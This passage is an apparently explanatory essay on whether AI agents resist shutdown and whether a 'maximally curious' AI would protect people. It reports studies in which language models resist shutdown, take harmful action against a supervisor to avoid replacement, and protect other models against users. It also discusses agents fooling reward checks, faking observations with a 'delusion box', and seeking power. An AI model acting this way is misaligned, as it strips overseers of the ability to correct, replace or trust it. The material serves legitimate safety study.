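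Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for surviving. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, it can expect 0.9 points. If it can prevent this without losing any points, it can expect 1 point, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even without any fear of death. It no longer has that reason once it has delivered the coffee. In his reply to Soares, Gwern adds that an agent whose training offers no later rewards will not learn to preserve itself, because surviving would earn it nothing.

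The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people often conclude too much from this argument. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that survival can help with one while harming another. If the robot also loses 2 points for defying a request to stop, delivering the coffee anyway leaves it with −1, so it will let itself be switched off. We therefore can't predict what an agent will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has.

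A request to stop also gives the agent information. This idea comes from work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on machines that are uncertain about what people want. If the robot cares about its owner and at first sees a 1% chance that its errand will cause harm worth −10 points, carrying on is worth 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89 points. When its owner shouts at it to stop, it raises its estimate of that chance to 30%. Carrying on is now worth 0.7 − 3, or −2.3 points, so it prefers to stop.

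This reply works only if the robot cares about harm to its owner, which is part of what alignment is supposed to achieve. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could argue that future agents won't care enough, but he says they have not yet done so convincingly. He is mainly concerned with shutdown when an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A far less dangerous agent could still be very hard to switch off.

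Some researchers try to train agents to be indifferent to how long they last. In work that Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The training rewarded agents for ending up in short and long games equally often, and for collecting as many coins as they could in either. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. But longer games often offer more coins, so indifferent agents can collect fewer on average. If a short game allows one coin and a long game two, an indifferent agent averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent lengthens the game and gets 2. The loss grows with the number of coins available only in long games.

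### What Turner's theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others, remaining in the one it picks. Because the agent cares about the long run, its best choice depends only on which final state has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, one to each. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and staying on is better in the other 18.

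The theorem generalises this kind of counting. It assumes a world with a finite number of states and an agent that acts optimally for its reward function. It also assumes a symmetry, roughly that the agent's options if it stays on include a copy of everything shutdown offers, and more. Under these assumptions, if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, staying on is optimal for at least half of the resulting functions. In this sense, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

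"Most" here refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers don't choose among them at random. They can choose one that highly rewards stopping on request. The theorem also doesn't show that training produces an agent that acts optimally for any particular reward function. It supports the claim that shutdown avoidance needs no special explanation, but it is little help in predicting how often real systems will show it.

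In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the argument account for training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in the situations it met during training. Under most of those functions, an agent in a new situation does better by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because it means that training has no effect on how the agent behaves in situations it hasn't already encountered. A person who has learned not to steal does not have to learn it again for each unfamiliar object, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly.

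### Drives as a product of evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the wish to survive and dominate because evolution gave humans both. Natural selection favoured animals that protected themselves. Machines have not gone through natural selection, so they need not have a survival instinct, however intelligent they become, unless someone builds one in.

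This is a good reply to the view that a survival drive comes automatically with intelligence, but not to Omohundro or Russell, whose arguments don't rely on instinct. When Russell brought up the coffee robot in an online discussion of the article, LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself after delivering the coffee, and that designers could add safeguards to its objective. So the two disagree mainly about how easily designers can specify those safeguards and whether designers will give machines goals that never end.

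Zador and LeCun also wrote before language models were capable enough to work as agents. A model could learn self-protective behaviour from its training text, which includes a lot of fiction about machines that want to live, even without an evolutionary history or any reasoning that survival would be useful.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known test of whether language models will let themselves be switched off. Thorstad reports the results. Thirteen models were given a list of maths problems. Partway through, they received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

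When the researchers told the models in advance to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) uses a similar test to look for the cause. The researchers mainly studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version of the test 1,000 times. Their measure of compliance was stricter, counting even a brief delay in accepting the shutdown as a failure.

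| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| No special instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the third version, the researchers also told Gemini exactly how to comply, because it had sometimes misunderstood what to do. Given the same instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, each complied in all 500 runs.

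The last two rows are the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when told it would be wiped and replaced, and should have kept resisting after finishing its work. Gemini's written reasoning also fits the simpler explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote about needing to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

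Google DeepMind does not claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival. Its team found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own, so small changes in wording matter a great deal. An instruction strong enough to produce full compliance could also hide a weak preference. But neither team attributes the resistance to a general drive to survive. Thorstad adds that the evidence comes from one kind of task, involves no serious harm and, once the instructions are clear, comes mostly from one model.

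A critic commenting on the DeepMind post argues that confusion over instructions doesn't explain the models' behaviour. He says the models seemed to recognise that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, which is the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, and then gave more weight to an explicit order when they got one. He expects this reasoning to become more influential as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the DeepMind researchers replies that he thinks the experiment shows only the models protecting a particular task, which is different from a general tendency, learned in training, to preserve themselves whenever possible.

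The two explanations are compatible. Unclear instructions left the models free to put the task first, which gave them an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. Their resistance to shutdown is a practical problem for developers, since real instructions are often unclear, but it is not evidence of a drive to survive. The models accepted shutdown as soon as the task was over, which is also consistent with LeCun's reply to Russell.

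### The threat of replacement

In one test from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", as Thorstad describes it, the model had access to a fictional company's emails and could work out from them that a supervisor intended to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took harmful action against the supervisor to prevent this in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In these runs the company's new direction also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model, so it had two possible motives.

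Anthropic tested each motive separately. Some models still acted against the supervisor when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. This is better evidence of self-preservation than the mathematical problems, because surviving would not have protected the model's goal. Explicit instructions not to cause harm reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

The scenario was also very artificial, and the models may have treated it as a story with an obvious continuation. Claude Opus 4 took the harmful action in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that it was not just playing along with a test, though a model's statements about what it believes may be unreliable.

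Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, criticise the study for relying on a few handwritten scenarios. They generated a much larger set of realistic situations in which nobody asked for anything harmful, and tested 21 language-model agents. Risky behaviour was common. Its frequency depended on the motive the scenario evoked, and depended heavily on the character the agent was given and whether the scenario was presented as real. The settings that control randomness hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues' self-preservation scores also come from constructed tests. A rate from any one of these tests describes a model's behaviour in a particular setting, and we should not read it as the strength of a drive.

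### Models that protect other models

The 2026 study *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes protect another AI model against the user's instructions, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In one scenario, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company called OpenBrain asked Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have ended another AI agent. All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, protected themselves or other models in at least some tests.

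In Palisade's test, a model could resist shutdown to complete the task the user had given it. Here, the task was to shut down the other model, so a model pursuing only its task would have done so. Nobody had given the models the goal of protecting others.

A drive for self-preservation would not explain this behaviour either, since the model's own survival was not at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that the behaviour became more common when models knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which people try to save those they care about and often strangers. They also mention other possible explanations, such as a general reluctance to harm other agents or something like solidarity among AI systems.

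The first explanation requires the fewest assumptions, because models are known to learn patterns from human text. It could also explain self-preservation, including the cases in Anthropic's study where survival would not have served the model's goal. Developers could test it by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories of people or machines resisting their own destruction, then comparing how they respond to the same shutdown request.

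## Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to build an AI that would try to understand the universe, and he argued that this goal would also make it safe. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His argument has three steps:

1. Developers can make an AI that wants, above all, to understand the universe.
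2. Such an AI will find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
3. It will therefore keep people alive and let them flourish.

In support of the second step, Musk said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity. In a transcript of the talk on Readwise, he says that he has never seen any evidence of aliens and that consciousness may be extremely rare. He was talking about the fragility of civilisation, but the point also supports his case for curiosity, because if ours is the only civilisation in this part of the galaxy, a curious AI would have no other nearby to study.

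Musk would rather make an AI curious than program morality into it. Anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he also worries that a moral goal could flip into its opposite. He calls this the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in the Super Mario games. CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* quotes him: "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time."

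Musk also wanted safeguards other than curiosity. In the same talk, he called for regulators to act as referees. More recently, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, he proposed that the leading AI companies test each other's models for safety before release.

### Later versions of the proposal

By November 2025, Musk was saying that an AI should value truth, beauty and curiosity. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods could drive it insane. His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith without letting them learn about it, and concludes that it must deliver them dead. Musk found beauty harder to define. He still saw curiosity as the value that would lead an AI to support humanity. In a January 2026 interview, he said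 more broadly that curiosity would "foster any form of sentience", according to StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*.

Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that xAI's mission to understand the universe implies everything else he wants. He reasoned that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so it should want intelligence to spread and last. It should also want humanity to continue, because a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go. He did not expect people to stay in control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed him on whether Grok, xAI's language model, would care about people, Musk said that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying.

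xAI's own documents put the idea somewhat differently. In the framework it published in June, xAI (2026) describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", so "helpful" stands where "curious" stood in Musk's original phrase. An earlier framework from xAI (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) both divide the main risks into malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, the 2025 framework accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, a threshold that AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls "crazy".

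An honesty test is relevant to the truth-seeking half of Musk's plan, but it can't show whether a model is curious, because a model could report its beliefs honestly without any drive to learn more.

### Can developers install this goal?

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He likes curiosity and shares Musk's discomfort with giving an AI one culture's morality. But he thinks developers could not make a maximally curious AI, and that such an AI would be dangerous if they did.

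His first objection is that reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and it passes every test of curiosity they can think of. Alexander describes several goals it might have learned instead of the intended one:

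| What the AI might have learned to want | What it might do once it is powerful enough |
|---|---|
| To know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system | Destroy the solar system, so that there is nothing left to be ignorant of |
| To know about everything that already exists | Stop people having children, who would only make things more complicated |
| To observe whatever is most complex according to a formula | Replace people with random noise |

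These outcomes are deliberately extreme, but smaller versions of the problem have already occurred. The last row is the noisy-TV problem with a much more powerful agent. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge that kept jumping over a skull was also doing what its curiosity reward encouraged. A language model might come closer to curiosity in the ordinary sense, because it was trained on so much writing about curious people. But an AI with ordinary human curiosity could still be dangerous, since people have done terrible things to find out what would happen.

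Alexander accepts that every AI company has trouble installing the goal it wants, but he thinks curiosity makes this harder for two reasons. First, developers can practise on an AI that follows orders while selling it for office work, but it is unclear how a maximally curious AI would be useful there. Second, he suspects that the goals closest to good curiosity are unusually bad, though he calls this speculative. An AI that almost learns the right kind of curiosity may want to dissect people, while one that almost learns to be helpful may just be annoying.

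Soares and another AI safety researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue similarly in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI to seek the truth does not reliably make it care about truth. They point out that after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This case is good evidence that a reasonable-sounding instruction can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence about training, because xAI had changed the model's instructions and not its goals.

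Patel argued that the training itself could go wrong, because reinforcement learning needs some way to check the AI's answers, and an AI can earn the reward by fooling the check. Musk replied that reality is the best check, because a badly designed rocket will blow up whatever the AI claims about it. That is true, and it would help to train an AI that understands rockets. But as Patel pointed out, an AI can be right about physics and still lie to people about what it has done. We also can't tell from a successful launch whether the AI wanted to understand rockets or only wanted the reward.

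Musk has since described Grok's training in terms that suggest pressure more than curiosity. The Russian report *Пытать суперинтеллект — не лучшая затея. Он может захотеть отомстить* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of Grok's reinforcement-learning logs read as if someone were holding a gun to its head and demanding an answer. He promised to use this kind of training more carefully. The logs may not reflect anything the model feels, but a system under strong pressure to produce answers need not be curious about the questions.

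### More interesting than what?

Suppose developers solve this problem and build an AI that wants above all to understand the universe. Musk's second step compares people with rocks, but this AI would compare them with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Zvi (2026) makes this criticism in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, and Patel put a version of it to Musk in the interview. Even if people are more interesting than rocks, they may be less interesting than something the AI could turn them into.

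Musk answered that wiping out humanity would give the AI only a few more identical robots and would lose all the information associated with people. He is right that a millionth copy of the same robot would teach the AI almost nothing, but as Zvi objects, the AI could make robots that differ from one another. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying people, the AI might prefer a race of intelligent lizards.

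We can also easily overestimate how interesting people are, because we are people ourselves. Most of us would rather hear about a neighbour's divorce than about the crystals in a Martian rock, and much of that preference comes from being human. What an AI found interesting would depend on the definition of curiosity it learned in training. People also disagree about what is interesting, so developers who avoid choosing whose morality to give an AI may have to choose whose curiosity to give it instead.

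Yudkowsky and Soares add that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. As an invented example, suppose a living society yields 10 units of knowledge for 100 units of resources, and a simulation of that society yields 9 units for 1. The simulation produces 90 times as much knowledge per unit of resources, so an AI that maximises this ratio will choose the simulation.

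An AI that maximises its total knowledge might run the simulation and keep the society too. But if the simulation has already revealed 9 of the 10 things the society could teach it, keeping the people alive adds only 1 unit of knowledge for 100 units of resources. The AI would learn more by using those resources for a particle accelerator that yielded 2 units. Alexander similarly expects a maximally curious superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) to scan everyone, run simulations from the scans, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

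Nobody knows the real numbers. If simulations of people were so poor that they yielded only 0.05 units of knowledge per unit of resources, the AI would do better to study the living society. People would be safe as long as this remained true, but a curious AI would have good reason to improve its simulations.

### Interest without kindness

In the third step of his argument, Musk assumes that an AI that finds people interesting will treat them well. Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might also want to compare the two by making half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Byrnes's imagined AI, which wonders how people behave when they are on fire, is also interested in people but would not treat them well.

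An AI rewarded for learning progress would lose interest in people once it stopped learning from them, even if its experiments on them had been kind. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown.

Zvi points out a further weakness in Musk's idea that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes, which is that the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Whether an AI would gain from that outcome depends on how its developers define its goal. In 2023, Musk described truth-seeking as minimising the error between what one thinks is true and what is true. An AI scored only on that error could improve its score by making the world simpler, and a world without people would be much easier to predict.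 An AI rewarded for learning new things would not gain from human extinction, because people would no longer do anything new for it to learn about.

### What would the AI have reason to preserve?

This difference is the basis of the best argument for Musk's plan. An agent that wants to keep learning quickly has a reason to preserve complex systems it can't yet predict. Living things are harder to predict than rocks, and intelligent beings are harder still. Such an AI would probably not exterminate humanity on a whim, which is an advantage over an AI with no interest in people.

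But this protection lasts only as long as people have something left to teach the AI, and it doesn't rule out experiments on them. Like the infants who banged the toy car, an AI might learn faster by interfering with people than by watching them. It could also destroy something before realising it was interesting.

A related argument is that the AI may be unable to recover information it destroys, and it can't know in advance what it will want to find out later. In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI will one day have a question that only living people can answer, and that the answer would be worth 500 units of knowledge. Keeping people alive is then worth an extra 50 units on average, far more than the 2 units from the accelerator. This is a strong reason for caution, especially early on, when the AI knows little about what it might be destroying.

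But the AI may not need everyone. If studying 1% of the population would answer the question just as well, it could keep about 80 million people and use the other 99% of the resources for something else. It might also decide that detailed records were enough. On this argument, the AI's curiosity protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects any particular person.

When Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for them and have chosen not to exterminate them. But people have also destroyed a lot of chimpanzee habitat outside those zones, and NASA launched a chimpanzee named Ham into space in 1961 partly because chimpanzees resemble us. Many of the people who campaign for chimpanzees care about their welfare, so the protected zones are not clear evidence of what curiosity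 alone would do.

Musk could also make curiosity one of several values. Alexander has no objection to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this is not the whole plan for making it safe. An AI that also cared about people's welfare would protect everyone, including people it found dull or had already studied thoroughly, if that concern outweighed its curiosity whenever the two conflicted. The protection would come from its concern for people, but curiosity would still be useful, since an AI that wants to help people has to find out what they need.

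Truth and beauty, the other two values on Musk's list, wouldn't make an AI care about people either. An AI that accepts only true beliefs can still harm people, and a valley can be beautiful with nobody in it. Musk came closer when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would remind Grok that humanity is "your daddy". He was joking, but that would be a reason for Grok to care about people whether or not they are interesting.

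### Could a curious AI discover morality?

Some people hope that an AI would come to care about people through its own discoveries. If there are moral truths, an AI that wants to understand everything should want to know them. It might work out that cruelty is wrong and stop being cruel. This would also answer Musk's question about whose morality to use, because the AI would not have to take its morality from anyone.

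Alexander shares a version of this hope. He would like AI to become a superintelligent moral reasoner that could improve on the values of its time. People once accepted slavery while believing in kindness and freedom, then noticed the contradiction and changed their minds. He wants to start the AI with some good principles, such as being moral as human literature understands morality. These principles matter because a reasoner that had never valued kindness or freedom would find no contradiction in slavery. Alexander also thinks developers should first learn to make an AI follow instructions, because they would get a moral reasoner wrong if they tried to build one now.

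An AI that started with only curiosity would need much more luck. Moral truths would have to exist, its methods would have to be able to find them, and finding them would have to change what it wanted. Philosophers disagree about all three conditions. Some think that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. Even if they are right, that reluctance might not outweigh an overwhelming desire for knowledge.

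The AI might also learn about morality without making moral judgements of its own. An anthropologist can learn every rule of a religion without joining it. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If so, an AI could write an excellent book on ethics and still dissect people to satisfy its curiosity.

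Patel made a similar point about physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. They made real discoveries, so they must have been good at seeking the truth about physics, but this did not make their governments any safer. Musk replied that someone who can't escape such a system will do physics within it. That may be fair to some of the scientists, but it doesn't help his argument, because he is accepting that people can seek the truth while serving a terrible cause. When Patel then asked why Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk again said that people are interesting.

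Doctors carried out many harmful experiments on people before their profession agreed on rules about consent. An AI that relied on its own research to discover the same rules might harm its first subjects before it did so.

### A goal that developers cannot take back

Alexander's last objection is that if the plan fails, an AI built to be curious above all has no reason to listen when Musk tells it to stop. If he instead builds an AI that follows orders, he can order it to be curious and still tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. Musk's own argument makes the problem worse, because he says that an AI must exist in order to understand the universe. That would give it an instrumental reason to avoid being switched off, just as the robot that has to fetch the coffee has one.

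Musk would reply that nobody can control an AI far more intelligent than people, so its values matter more than its obedience. If he is right, Alexander's plan won't work forever. But developers would then have only one chance to choose the right values, which is a reason to give the AI concern for people directly instead of hoping that it will follow from curiosity. Until AI becomes that intelligent, building it to accept correction would give developers a chance to fix their mistakes.

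Curiosity also doesn't avoid the difficulties that Musk sees in programming morality. Alexander points out that Musk would still be deciding what the AI should want, only less directly. Alexander also saw little evidence in 2023 that moral training tends to flip into its opposite. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT firmly against praising Hitler, and he had never seen it start doing so as a result. If goals did tend to flip, a curious AI could come to prefer boring moon rocks to interesting people.

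Musk now seems willing to choose a morality for AI. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he wants to give AI what he calls American values, including freedom of thought and action. He acknowledged that not everyone shares them but said he likes them. These values would probably protect people better than curiosity would, because an AI that valued people's freedom would have a reason not to keep them in tanks, even if it could learn a lot from them there.

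## What has been proved about agents that seek knowledge?

The debate over Musk's plan relies mostly on thought experiments. Researchers have also proved theorems about agents that seek knowledge, although these agents are too idealised to build. Most of these agents are variants of AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives simpler worlds more weight. A world described by a k-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so a 10-bit world counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the worlds that contradict what it has observed, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent can achieve a higher average, though another agent may do better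 in a particular world. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that badly chosen starting weights can keep it from ever learning to act optimally.

### Wanting only to learn

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau kept AIXI's way of weighing possible worlds but replaced its reward with knowledge. His agent has no assigned task and needs no teacher. Because knowledge is its only final goal, it is a much purer case of curiosity than a game-playing agent with a curiosity bonus.

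The 2011 agent seeks observations that it thought improbable. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is

utility = −ρ(h)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed by some future date, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the worlds that fit h. If it begins with eight equally likely worlds and its observations leave only two, its utility rises from −1 to −0.25.

This works when nothing in the world is random. Otherwise the agent has the noisy-TV problem, as Orseau acknowledged in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by making the agent seek information gain about which world it is in:

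expected information gain = E[ Σ w(ν | after) × log₂( w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) ) ]

Here ν is a possible world, w is the agent's belief in it before or after an observation, and the sum covers every world the agent considers. E is the average over everything it might observe. The same quantity can be written as a subtraction:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the observation − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in

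The subtraction removes the noise. In the examples below, uncertainty is in bits:

| What the agent looks at | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if it knew the true world | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dot of static, black or white at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sealed envelope holding a red or a blue card | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A toss of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

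The 2011 agent responds only to its current uncertainty, so it values the static as much as the envelope, while the 2013 agent opens the envelope and ignores the static. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of agent have the same goal in a world without randomness, where knowing the true world would leave no uncertainty.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the 2013 agent learns to predict the consequences of even the actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee. Aslanides explains in *AIXIjs* that AIXI eventually learns how much reward its own behaviour brings, but may never find out that different behaviour would have brought more.

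Orseau and colleagues also proved that their agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. In a trap where every action leads to the same observation, the agent has nothing left to learn. Orseau pointed out in the interview that an agent whose only goal was to predict its future correctly might jump into such a trap on purpose. Zvi's worry that an AI might simplify the world to reduce its errors therefore applies to an agent that seeks accurate predictions, but not to this one.

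These proofs assume that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one and that the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. A neural network meets neither assumption, and the proofs do not cover the approximations of information gain that engineers use.

### The delusion box

Agents may also cheat by changing what they observe. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever comes back from the world, and the agent sees only the result. A cleaning robot with a delusion box could make its camera show a clean floor instead of cleaning the floor.

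Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ in what they want:

- A reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that it has a box. If it expects 0.6 per step without one, it will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists.
- A goal-seeking agent wants observations showing that it has reached its goal, and it wants them soon. In their example, each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes two, faking it is worth 256 times as much, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only slightly above 1 in 256.
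- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same image forever.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the program, so it already knows what the box will show. To learn more, it has to look at the world.

Ring and Orseau presented these as arguments, not complete proofs. Their argument covers a knowledge-seeking agent that can already foresee the results of its actions, and they expected one that is still learning to behave similarly. They claimed only that the agent would not use the box consistently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the argument may fail if the box can produce true randomness, because the 2011 agent values observations it cannot predict. The 2013 agent should not seek this randomness, since random observations would give it no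 information about which world it is in.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's goal is too specialised to solve the problem for the many other kinds of AI. A cleaning robot needs clean floors as its goal, so its designers still need a way to stop it from faking them.

The argument also assumes that the agent can change what it sees but not how it measures its own learning. In a real machine, a program calculates the curiosity reward as a number, and training reinforces whatever behaviour raises it. Such a machine may learn to interfere with the calculation, much as Metoyer's agents could earn reward by resetting their needs. A robot that could erase what it knew about a puzzle might also earn the same reward for solving the puzzle again.

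Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. But they argued only that it would not fool itself with illusions it created. They did not consider how it would treat people, who are part of the world it wants to know about. Because the agent can't satisfy itself with an invented experiment, it has a reason to carry out a real one, which may be cruel.

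A knowledge-seeking agent may also seek a great deal of control. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open will acquire power, even when this brings no immediate reward. The argument concerns idealised agents, but the reasoning is familiar from instrumental convergence, since an agent with more resources can answer more questions.

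### Agents that can lose their minds

Ring and Orseau then considered a world that can rewrite an agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact. They argued that, in a simplified case, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. Designers who reward an entirely different task could therefore produce something very like a survival drive.

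A knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it can't keep learning if something replaces it with a simpler program. But it would fail at its goal if it were perfectly safe in a sealed room with nothing new to see. It would therefore accept some danger in return for knowledge, while a pure survival agent would not. Either agent would have a reason to resist a developer who wanted to change its code.

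The reward assigned to death can also determine whether an agent seeks or avoids it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier work that treats death as a state with zero reward forever. An agent whose rewards are all negative then prefers to die, because zero is higher than any total it could get by surviving.

A survival agent may also stop exploring. If an action might make the agent temporarily lose its code, the agent can decide never to try it again, and so never discover that the action has become harmless.

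### Trying everything

Exploring forever has the opposite problem, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable world, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best that any agent could get from the same position. An agent that has fallen into a pit can meet this standard, because no agent could do better from there.

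Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind will end up destroyed or incapacitated unless its world at some point offers nearly maximal reward forever. An incapacitated agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They compare this kind of safety to that of a mental hospital where patients cannot have pens, since someone who can't get hold of anything dangerous has also lost many ordinary abilities.

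The proof works roughly as follows, taking an unmarked button as an example:

1. The agent has pressed the button 50 times and gained nothing.
2. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the 51st press brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent has to become optimal in that world too, so it can't stop at 50 presses.
4. The same is true after any number of presses, so the agent keeps returning to the button forever.
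5. If each press has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

With a 1% risk per press, the chance of surviving 100 presses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of surviving 500 is about 0.7%.

A more sensible agent would learn from its narrow escapes and make later experiments safer. If its first experiment carried a 1% risk of destroying it, and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, it would have about a 98% chance of surviving an endless series. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot do this, because it has to keep returning to dangerous options in case they have become good.

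The theorem covers any event, not just the agent's destruction. If such an agent kept having a real chance to cause a disaster that killed many people, it would eventually cause it, whether or not it wanted the disaster or found people interesting.

The theorem concerns agents that are guaranteed to do well at earning reward, so it does not directly cover Orseau's agents. But two of the agents it covers, BayesExp and Inq, explore by temporarily acting like a knowledge-seeking agent. The proof that a knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps does not make the agent safe in an unfamiliar world. The agent can avoid traps it has recognised, but until it recognises a trap, that trap may look like a good place to learn something.

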